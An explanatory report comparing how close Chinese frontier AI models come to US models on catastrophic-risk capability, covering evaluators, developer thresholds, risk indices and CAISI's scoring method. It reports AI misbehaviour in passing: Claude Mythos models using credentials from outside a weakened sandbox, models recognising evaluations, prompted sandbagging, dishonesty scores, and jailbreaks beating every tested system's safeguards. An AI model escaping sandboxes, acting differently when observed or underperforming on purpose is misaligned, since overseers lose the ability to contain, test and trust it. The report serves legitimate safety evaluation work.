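# How closely Chinese frontier AI systems match US systems in catastrophic-risk capability

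## What it means for Chinese systems to approach US risk levels

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and nearly all of them come from companies in the United States and China. Governments, companies and independent researchers test these models for catastrophic-risk capability, which is the ability to contribute to mass harm, mainly through cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or AI acting outside human control. There is no agreed threshold for mass harm, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling dangerous models, for example, uses thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

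The comparison matters because a US company can restrict only its own models. Those restrictions improve safety much less if an equally dangerous model is free to download elsewhere. Whether such a model is available now, or will be soon, depends partly on test results and partly on what people mean by Chinese systems "approaching" American ones.

### Who builds the models and who tests them

Four Chinese developers come up most often. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, makes the models of the same name. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, also in Beijing and known as Zhipu AI until 2025, makes GLM. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes Qwen. The two US developers whose safety documents matter most here are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

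The US government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), dates from 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In China, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, publishes a risk index that combines a model's dangerous capability with the weakness of its safety behaviour. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, both builds models and evaluates them for frontier risks.

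Developers also test their own models and publish the results in a system card, a long document released with the model. Sometimes they let outside groups test a model before release. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), UK AISI, the security firm Frontier Design, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do unaided, all tested Anthropic's newest model before its release.

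### What a dangerous-capability test measures

A dangerous-capability test measures how well a model does on a task that stands in for a step towards serious harm. The simplest kind is a set of questions. The UK AI Security Institute keeps two private sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Its human experts, mostly PhD holders, score about 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set, which provides a baseline for models' scores. Other tests give the model tools and a simulated computer network, and let it attempt an attack on its own.

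Uplift studies come closest to measuring the real worry, because they test what people can do with a model's help. Researchers give one group an AI model and another only the internet, then compare their results. In one such study by the British institute, non-experts wrote plans for a virus-recovery experiment, and those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). These studies are slow and expensive, so comparisons across countries rely mostly on question sets and automated tasks, which are cheap enough to run on dozens of models.

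Any such score is better read as a minimum than as the model's limit, because it depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the best performance through prompts, tools, settings and the amount of text they allow the model to generate. A scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools and split up a job, can raise scores considerably. The institute reports that on a public software-engineering test in late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate of the best models by almost 40%. It also acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

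The discussion so far has been about capability, or what a model can do when someone gets the best out of it. A test may instead measure propensity, which is what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for the dangerous behaviour. For example, the British institute found that models could sandbag, or deliberately underperform in a test, when a prompt told them to. Its study, which covered models released up to October 2025, found no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

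Capability and propensity can even move in opposite directions. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Yet Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering.

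However, Mythos 5.2 also remarked more often than any other recent Claude model, apart from its sibling Fable 5.2, that it might be under evaluation. Anthropic admits that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict. The problem extends beyond Claude. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

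Finally, a test may measure how well safeguards limit the dangerous help a determined user can extract from the product as sold. The tester tries to "jailbreak" the system, meaning to talk or trick it past its protections. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that jailbreaking one took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking the other. It also got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

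A single score that combines the three will be misleading, because a model that refuses to answer a weapons question gets the same zero as a model that can't answer it.

### Open and closed models, and two kinds of safeguard

A trained model consists of its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers adjusted in training. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through an app or a paid connection. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and modify them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models are closed. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of their main models, while Alibaba publishes those of much of the Qwen family but keeps some of its strongest versions closed.

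Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the model. They remain in place when the weights are released, though someone who has the weights can often remove them with further training. System-level safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account bans that a provider operates around the model, and they don't apply to copies that people download and run themselves.

Anthropic's current products show how one set of weights can yield two very different levels of practical danger. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is on sale to everyone. Separate screening programs, called classifiers, block requests for things like penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research, and an older Claude model answers in Fable's place. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields,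 and organisations must apply for access to it. The classifiers would offer no protection if Anthropic published the weights.

Developers do not rely solely on training models to behave well, either. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection and says that the company depends heavily on sandboxing during research, because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment (training a model to behave as intended) to prevent harm. Most of those layers exist only where the developer controls the computers running the model.

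### The thresholds US developers use

Several AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will find and manage catastrophic risks. The core of such a policy is a rule that if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, called a capability threshold, the company must have certain protections in place or stop.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each area of risk, High and Critical. By its own summary, a model at High could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a model at Critical could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it deploys a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. The 2025 framework adds that at Critical, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1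 and CB-2, roughly separate known weapons from new ones.

| Developer and area | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High: gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering or synthesis cycle with no human intervention |
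| OpenAI, cybersecurity | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | High: has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Critical: fully automates AI research |
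| Anthropic, chemistry and biology | CB-1: gives significant help to people with basic technical training in making known weapons | CB-2: gives significant help in making novel weapons of catastrophic potential |

The newest US models have moved up this table quickly, at least in cybersecurity. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. On 7 August 2026 it said that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. OpenAI's reason was that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without anyone guiding each step.

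GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for security researchers, followed on 5 November. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI also rated this model Critical, up from High for its predecessor, and limited access to vetted customers. OpenAI says the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system behind much of the internet.

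In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judged that the model had reached the first of the company's two weapons thresholds, CB-1, but not the second, CB-2. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either, and the blogger thezvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long review of the November system card. Part of the evidence was an exercise in which teams worked on scientific scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that the teams' submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with the earlier Opus 5.5. However, no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

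Anthropic also decided that Mythos 5.2 falls short of its second cyber tier, which is for models that can run entire cyber operations autonomously while inventing new offensive methods and adapting to keep access to a target. OpenAI defines its Critical level differently, so the labels alone don't show that Astra is more dangerous at hacking than Mythos 5.2.

The position on AI research is less clear. Anthropic's threshold there concerns a doubling of the pace of progress, and the company said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that its internal use of the model had not had that effect. thezvi objected that the estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, which includes two. The day after the release, Anthropic said in an update to its S-1, the filing a US company makes before it sells shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. Its reason was the progress it expects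 from future models, which its rule also counts.

All this is reason to be cautious about relying on thresholds. Many of the judgements are precautionary. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons, which is a weaker finding than showing that the models do help. Companies also revise the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes revised thresholds for novel weapons and for AI research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, prompted partly by models reaching levels that were hypothetical when OpenAI first defined them.

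Outside reviewers have found these documents imprecise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. One recurring fault was that policies used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. None of the twelve companies is Chinese. Someone other than the developer therefore usually has to judge whether a Chinese model has crossed High or CB-1, using an American company's loosely worded standard.

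### Three meanings of "approach"

"Chinese systems are approaching US risk levels" can mean that the score gap is small, with the best Chinese model scoring nearly as high as the best US model on the same test at the same date. It can also mean that the time lag is short, with a Chinese developer releasing a model at a given level soon after a US developer first did. Or it can mean that models from both countries have crossed the same capability threshold, however far apart their scores are.

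Score gaps, time lags and risk thresholds can lead to very different conclusions about how close Chinese and US systems are. Suppose, as an invented example, that experts have set the threshold on a test of some dangerous skill at 90 points. The best US model scores 150, and a new Chinese model scores 100, a level that US models reached four months earlier. The 50-point gap looks like a wide American lead, while the four-month lag looks like almost none. Both models are over the threshold, so by the experts' standard both can do the dangerous thing.

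No one has made an arithmetical mistake here. The gap and the lag are tied together by the speed of US progress. On the day the Chinese model comes out, the score gap equals whatever US models have gained since they stood at the Chinese model's level:

score gap = time lag × average US progress per month

In the example, US models gained 50 points in four months, or 12.5 a month. If they had gained 5 a month, the same four-month lag would have produced a gap of only 20 points. The score gap can therefore widen because US progress has sped up, even if Chinese developers remain the same number of months behind.

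A gap in points is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale. Fifty points might separate a clever student from an expert, or one expert from another. Some researchers put different tests on a common scale with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from a table of passes and failures. A gap in months is easier to understand, which may be why public discussion so often uses months. The UK AI Security Institute cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind closed ones in 2025. That figure is only a rough guide to the lag between China and the US, since some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

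Which meaning matters depends on who is asking. Defenders need the time lag to judge how long they have to fix software before attackers can download a tool as good as today's best US model. An official needs the threshold to judge whether a novice can already get serious help with a known pathogen. Once a model can give that help, it matters little for this purpose that another model scores 50 points higher.

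Whether two models match by the threshold measure depends on which threshold is used. If the invented example had a second threshold at 130 points, both models would still be over the lower one but only the US model would be over the upper one, though their scores and the four-month gap between them would be unchanged. OpenAI's High and Critical are two such thresholds. Astra has passed Critical in cybersecurity, so a Chinese model could match it at High and still fall short at Critical.

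## The case that Chinese systems already carry similar risk

The strongest version of the view that Chinese systems already carry similar risk concerns the danger a released system poses in practice, so it is compatible with American models scoring higher. A Chinese model can be as dangerous as the world's best if it is good enough to help with a serious attack and either complies with requests for that help or is easy to jailbreak. A weaker model with thin safeguards may therefore do as much harm as a stronger one behind good filters.

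Most of the evidence comes from two Chinese institutions. Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in November 2025, the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory published two analyses of frontier risks, in July 2025 and February 2026. Both institutions tested American models alongside Chinese ones, and neither has an obvious motive to make Chinese models look dangerous.

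Their testing matters more because Chinese developers publish so little themselves. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a count by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in only 31 cases, and only nine of those results were out by launch day. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, although the companies may have run tests in private. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for US developers, so we can't use its figures to measure how far the two countries differ.

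### How Concordia turns test results into a risk index

Concordia's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It looked at cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

Concordia first runs each model through standard tests called benchmarks, some of which measure dangerous capability. For cyber, these include WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice exam on knowledge useful to attackers, and part of CyberSecEval 2, in which the model tries to exploit software flaws. They also include CyBench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises in which the model tries to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text.

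Other benchmarks measure how safely the model behaves. Some count how often it refuses harmful questions about biology or chemistry. StrongReject tests whether it resists 31 jailbreak methods, and MASK tests whether it stays honest. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning for loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its capabilities, actions and intentions.

Concordia uses these results to give each model a Capability Score, where higher means more dangerous ability, and a Safety Score, where higher means better protection. It combines the two into a Risk Index, which rises with capability and falls with safety. A developer's next model can therefore have a higher index without being more capable, if it refuses less.

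Concordia also identifies what it calls the Risk Pareto Frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. The frontier can therefore include both a very capable model with good safeguards and a much weaker one with poor safeguards.

### What the first report found

The headline figures are for the highest Risk Index any model had reached by a given date. Over one year, this maximum rose 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control. Press coverage presented the report as showing that Chinese models were nearing US "frontier risks".

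A running maximum rises only when a new model exceeds it, so it can't fall even if every later model is safer than the one that set it. The four percentages also pool all 15 developers, so they measure how the worst case across the whole field changed and don't compare China with the United States.

The results for individual model families say more about the two countries:

| Model family | Developer's country | Trend in the Risk Index over the year |
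|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude | United States | Consistently low in all four domains |
| Grok | United States | Sharp increase in loss of control |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax | China | Early spikes, then declines, in cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Hunyuan (from Tencent) | China | Steep rise in biological risks |

The index supports the idea that Chinese systems already carry similar risk, or more. Several Chinese model families went through periods of elevated risk while GPT and Claude, which come from the two American companies whose dangerous-capability ratings people worry about most, stayed low. But the split isn't strictly national, since Grok is American and doesn't fit it. The Chinese families' declines in risk are also hard to explain if the index measures capability. DeepSeek and Alibaba were presumably not building less and less capable models, so the likelier explanation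 is that their newer models refused more.

Capability grew quickly across the field. In one year the top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 on WMDP-Cyber, from 55.4 to 91.7 on the exploitation test and from 25.0 to 40.0 on CyBench, and some models overtook human experts on certain biology benchmarks. Safety did not improve as quickly. Concordia found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, scored far higher on capability than models that answer directly, but about the same on safety.

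Developers also differed on the safety tests. On StrongReject, 40% of models scored above 80 and 20% scored below 60. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80. Honesty was poor in almost all models, with just four scoring above 80 on MASK and 30% scoring below 50. Resistance to misuse was therefore a large part of what distinguished GPT and Claude from the Chinese families.

The finding closest to showing parity in capability comes from comparing closed models with open-weight ones, which most leading Chinese developers release. Concordia found the two groups generally level on both capability and safety, except in the biological domain, where open-weight models were notably lower. However, this comparison covers models broadly, including American open-weight ones, and Concordia adds that the most capable models are predominantly closed. Two groups can have similar averages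 even when one contains nearly all of the most capable models, which matter most for catastrophic risk.

### Concordia's 2026 updates

The later reports give mixed results. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the report for the first quarter of 2026 on 29 May. Its headline was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Better misuse safeguards lower the index in the cyber, biological and chemical domains, even if the models are becoming more capable.

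Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. On 12 August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The reported rise is much larger than the 17% to 50% of the year before, but the figures are comparable only if both versions use the same tests and scale, and these tend to change in a new version.

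The threshold may be stronger evidence, because crossing a common threshold is one of the three meanings of "approach". It supports the parity view only if Chinese models are among the models that crossed it, and did so because of their capabilities. If the threshold is a level of the Risk Index, a model could also reach it through weak safeguards.

The actions of Chinese companies and officials also hint at similar risk. In September and October, Concordia AI highlighted a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi, and warnings from China's AI regulator about loss of control and the use of AI in biology. The Indian Express reports that China's latest AI Safety Governance Framework lists models that deceive evaluators, conceal capabilities or bypass safety controls among the risks, though it imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities. A company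 has little commercial reason to hold back a model it considers harmless. But these precautions, like several of the American threshold decisions, may reflect uncertainty more than demonstrated danger.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's green, yellow and red zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory sorts models into zones instead of scoring them on an index. Its method comes from a framework it wrote with Concordia, so its evidence and Concordia's are less independent than they look. The tests are separate, but the same people helped define what counts as a risk.

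Under the framework, an evaluator considers three things together: the model's deployment environment, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. In a hypothetical case, the environment is a setup that gives the model tools and internet access, the source is a criminal gang, and the capability is finding flaws in hospital software. Changing any of the three changes the risk. For example, the same model poses less of a threat if it has no connection to the outside world.

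Red lines mark outcomes that the framework treats as unacceptable. Yellow lines are early warnings, each tied to a concrete scenario that could contribute to one of those outcomes. In the hospital example, an attack that shuts down emergency care across a country might lie beyond a red line, and a model's ability to break into a realistic copy of one hospital's network might be a yellow one. A model's position relative to the lines determines its zone, and each zone has a consequence:

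- In the green zone, the risk is manageable, and the developer can deploy the model as usual while continuing to monitor it.
- In the yellow zone, the developer needs stronger protections and should control deployment.
- In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

AI45Lab, which maintains the framework's project page, recommends that developers repeat the assessment periodically. It lists seven risk areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and fraud by AI agents acting together.

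The July 2025 analysis tested recent Chinese and US models, including ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic. It placed all of them in the green or yellow zone, meaning that none crossed a red line. No model crossed the yellow line in cyber offence, but most did in persuasion. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. It also placed a few reasoning models in that zone for self-replication and deception.

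This result appeals to those who hold the parity view because the same labels apply to both countries' models. If an American model and a Chinese model are both yellow for persuasion, the framework calls for the same response to each. It is fair to conclude, on the framework's own terms, that the two models are at parity in the threshold sense.

A shared zone shows little about how close the two are, because the zones are wide. In the invented example from the first section, with a threshold at 90 points, models scoring 100 and 150 would both be yellow if the red line were above 150. The result also dates from July 2025. More than a year later, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, where the Shanghai team had found every model green. OpenAI and the Shanghai team define their levels differently, so a Critical rating can't be converted into a colour. But US models have clearly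 advanced since the analysis, so a shared zone in 2025 is weak evidence of a shared zone now.

The February 2026 analysis, version 1.5, is an incremental update that makes several of the tests harder. It adds 17 complex scenarios to PACEbench, a benchmark that has models attack realistic simulated systems. It finds that current reasoning models are markedly better at persuasion and manipulation than earlier generations. It also finds that when 1% to 5% of a model's training data was contaminated, the model became dishonest in unrelated subjects as well. That risk applies to every developer that trains on data it can't fully check, and the result doesn't show whether Chinese or US models are more dishonest.

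Some of these areas don't isolate capability either. AI45Lab's description of scheming includes dishonesty under pressure and sandbagging, and its self-replication category covers both the ability and the propensity to replicate. A model can land in a worse zone than a more capable model because of how it tends to behave.

### What happens when safeguards enter the score

The inference from "similar risk index" to "similar capability" fails, and some invented numbers make it easy to see why. Suppose that both scores run from 0 to 100, and that the index multiplies capability by the share of protection that is missing:

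risk index = capability × (100 − safety) / 100

This simple rule is for illustration. It moves in the same directions as Concordia's index, though the weighting need not be the same.

| Invented model | Capability | Safety | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 90 | 8 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Model C | 40 | 80 | 8 |

Model A is the most capable of the three, but Model B's risk index is nearly four times as high. Model C has the same risk index as A although it is only half as capable. If A were American and C Chinese, a journalist could truthfully report that the Chinese model had reached the American one's level of risk, and readers would greatly overestimate what the Chinese model can do.

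The same arithmetic applies to changes over time. If B's developer trained it to refuse more and raised its safety score to 90, its index would drop from 30 to 6 with no change in capability. Similarly, a model that scores 50 for capability and 60 for safety has an index of 20. That index would rise 31%, to 26.2, if capability rose to 65.5 with safety unchanged, or if safety fell to 47.6 with capability unchanged. A reader who sees only the 31% rise can't tell which of these happened.

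A different formula would not remove the problem. For instance, averaging capability with missing protection gives A 45, B 55 and C 30. B is still the riskiest and A the most capable, but A and C are no longer tied. So whether one model is "nearing" another can depend on the formula, even if nobody disputes the test results.

Claude Opus 4.5 is a real example of the same pattern. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that it had the lowest score of any frontier model at the time on the risk index of a separate project, the AI Dashboard. Anthropic was promoting the model's high coding scores during the same period, so its low risk score should not be read as a sign that it was the least capable model on the list.

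Concordia's Capability Score is the useful measure for comparing capability, because a model's Risk Index doesn't show how close it is to the frontier. The 2025 report's capability findings also support parity less than its risk findings do, since closed models held most of the top places and the leading closed models are American. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian argues that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, while people kept describing China as catching up. She thinks they did so partly because they mistook individual examples for the whole landscape.

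Even a Capability Score is only an indirect measure of actual harm. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning of an "evaluation gap", meaning that "benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". This affects both countries' models. Two models with the same score on a multiple-choice exam about hacking may perform quite differently against a defended network.

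### Why count safeguards at all

Concordia built the index to learn whether frontier risks are increasing or decreasing and where the safety gaps are most severe, which a ranking by capability can't show. It also wanted an assessment it could repeat. Developers' own assessments follow no common standard and lack independent verification, and one-off studies by outsiders don't track changes over time. The index combines capability and safety, so a regulator can see whether safeguards are keeping pace with capabilities. Safeguards for reasoning models did not keep pace in 2025.

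Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, gives a separate reason to count safeguards in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). He discusses a paper he co-wrote on how AI might contribute to a major terrorist attack, and expects such an attack to involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one. He and his co-authors define a major attack as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. He says that when a developer controls every point of access, a well-developed set of tools can make a model very secure against consistent misuse, though not perfectly so. If he is right, the most capable model could be a less likely source of disaster than a moderately capable one without safeguards.

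Casper's definition also sets a far lower threshold than OpenAI's, at 50 casualties rather than thousands. More models can plausibly meet a lower threshold, so it matters less which of them scores highest. A Chinese model some way behind the best American one might still be capable enough to help cause 50 casualties, and how dangerous it is would then depend largely on its safeguards.

The Safety Score, however, describes a model before anyone has removed its refusals, so the index can make an open-weight model look safer than it is. In the invented example, stripping Model B of all its protection would raise its index from 30 to 60, which is its capability score. The index would still reach 60 if the developer had first raised the model's safety score to 90.

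## The case that Chinese systems remain months behind

Once someone has removed the refusals from an open-weight model, the harm it can help to cause depends mainly on its capability. The evidence on capability fairly consistently favours the United States. The best Chinese model at a given date tends to perform about as well as the best American model from roughly half a year earlier. This lag does not mean that Chinese models are safe.

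Several observers have reached similar estimates. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China's top models lagged American ones by "several months or more". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. By that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. In late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

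The best-documented evidence comes from CAISI, which tested a series of leading Chinese models and explained its method. CAISI is not neutral, because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate "adversary" AI systems and its parent department wants American AI to win. Epoch AI, which is outside government, gets a similar result. This supports CAISI's finding, although the two use some of the same public benchmarks.

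### Four evaluations, from DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best US model beat V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. Its lead was largest in software engineering and cyber, where it solved over 20% more tasks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report showed American AI dominating and DeepSeek "trailing far behind". CAISI did not estimate the gap in months.

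Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation on 12 December. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The table gives some of the model's scores outside cybersecurity, as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
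| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

Kimi beat Opus 4 in graduate-level science and on both mathematics tests, and it narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of them. But CAISI found it weaker than both American models, which were already months old, at agentic software and cyber tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. "Trailing far behind" therefore describes the exam-style results poorly, though it fits the practical work better.

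In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, dated 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated a lag of about eight months. It tested the model in April on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Overall, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a much shorter lag, with V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old.

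Much of the disagreement comes from which tests each side used. DeepSeek selected the benchmarks for its technical report, while CAISI committed to its list in advance so that it could not choose tests by their results. CAISI's list also included two held-out tests. One was PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. The other was a non-public part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, on which V4 Pro scored 46%, against 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. On GPQA, which is public, V4 Pro was only one point behind Opus 4.6. We would expect this smaller gap if developers train towards well-known tests. But PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are also harder than GPQA for all three models, so V4 Pro may instead be worse at hard problems.

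Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and had overall capabilities similar to GPT-5.2's. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so the lag was about six months. Z.ai again rated its own model more favorably, placing GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its private software test.

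Careless testing is unlikely to explain these results. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with the settings Z.ai recommends and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that nothing was misconfigured. It also used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, where scores were 5–10% lower without it.

Some of the drop from eight months to six may come from a change in CAISI's tests rather than from real progress. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on all seven software, science and mathematics benchmarks in CAISI's July results. By then, CAISI had stopped counting abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest subjects.

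CAISI has not published an overall score for a Chinese model since. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, covers only cybersecurity. On 8 November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that CAISI had a new name (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), no permanent leader and no recent publications. CAISI's latest public estimate of the overall lag therefore predates GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.2.

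### How CAISI turns test results into one score

CAISI needs a common scale because not every model has a score on every benchmark. Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on OTIS-AIME 2025, so that exam can't show whether a later model is better. Item response theory (IRT), which researchers originally developed for human exams, helps with both problems because it accounts for each task's difficulty.

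CAISI uses the one-parameter version, which is the simplest. It sets the chance that a model solves a task at

P(success) = σ(θ − δ)

where θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises towards 100% as ability exceeds difficulty and falls towards zero as difficulty exceeds ability.

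To estimate these quantities, CAISI starts with a table of each model's result on each task. For GLM-5.2, the table covered 35 models and 15 benchmarks, including older ones such as MMLU-Pro that help to place past and new models on the same scale. CAISI then computes the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. Tasks get a high difficulty if only the strongest models solve them, and models get a high ability if they solve difficult tasks.

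In the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to each of the five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain, so that a software test with 489 problems would not swamp a mathematics test with 30. V4 Pro attempted only some of the tasks in one cyber benchmark, so CAISI used the fitted IRT model to estimate its score on the whole set.

The scale is easiest to understand through odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and a 90% chance means odds of 9. In the one-parameter model, a model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task and we divide one's odds by the other's, the difficulty cancels out:

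e^(θ₁ − δ) / e^(θ₂ − δ) = e^(θ₁ − θ₂)

So a given difference in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds, as in chess Elo ratings. The ratio of two models' odds is 10^(difference in points / 400).

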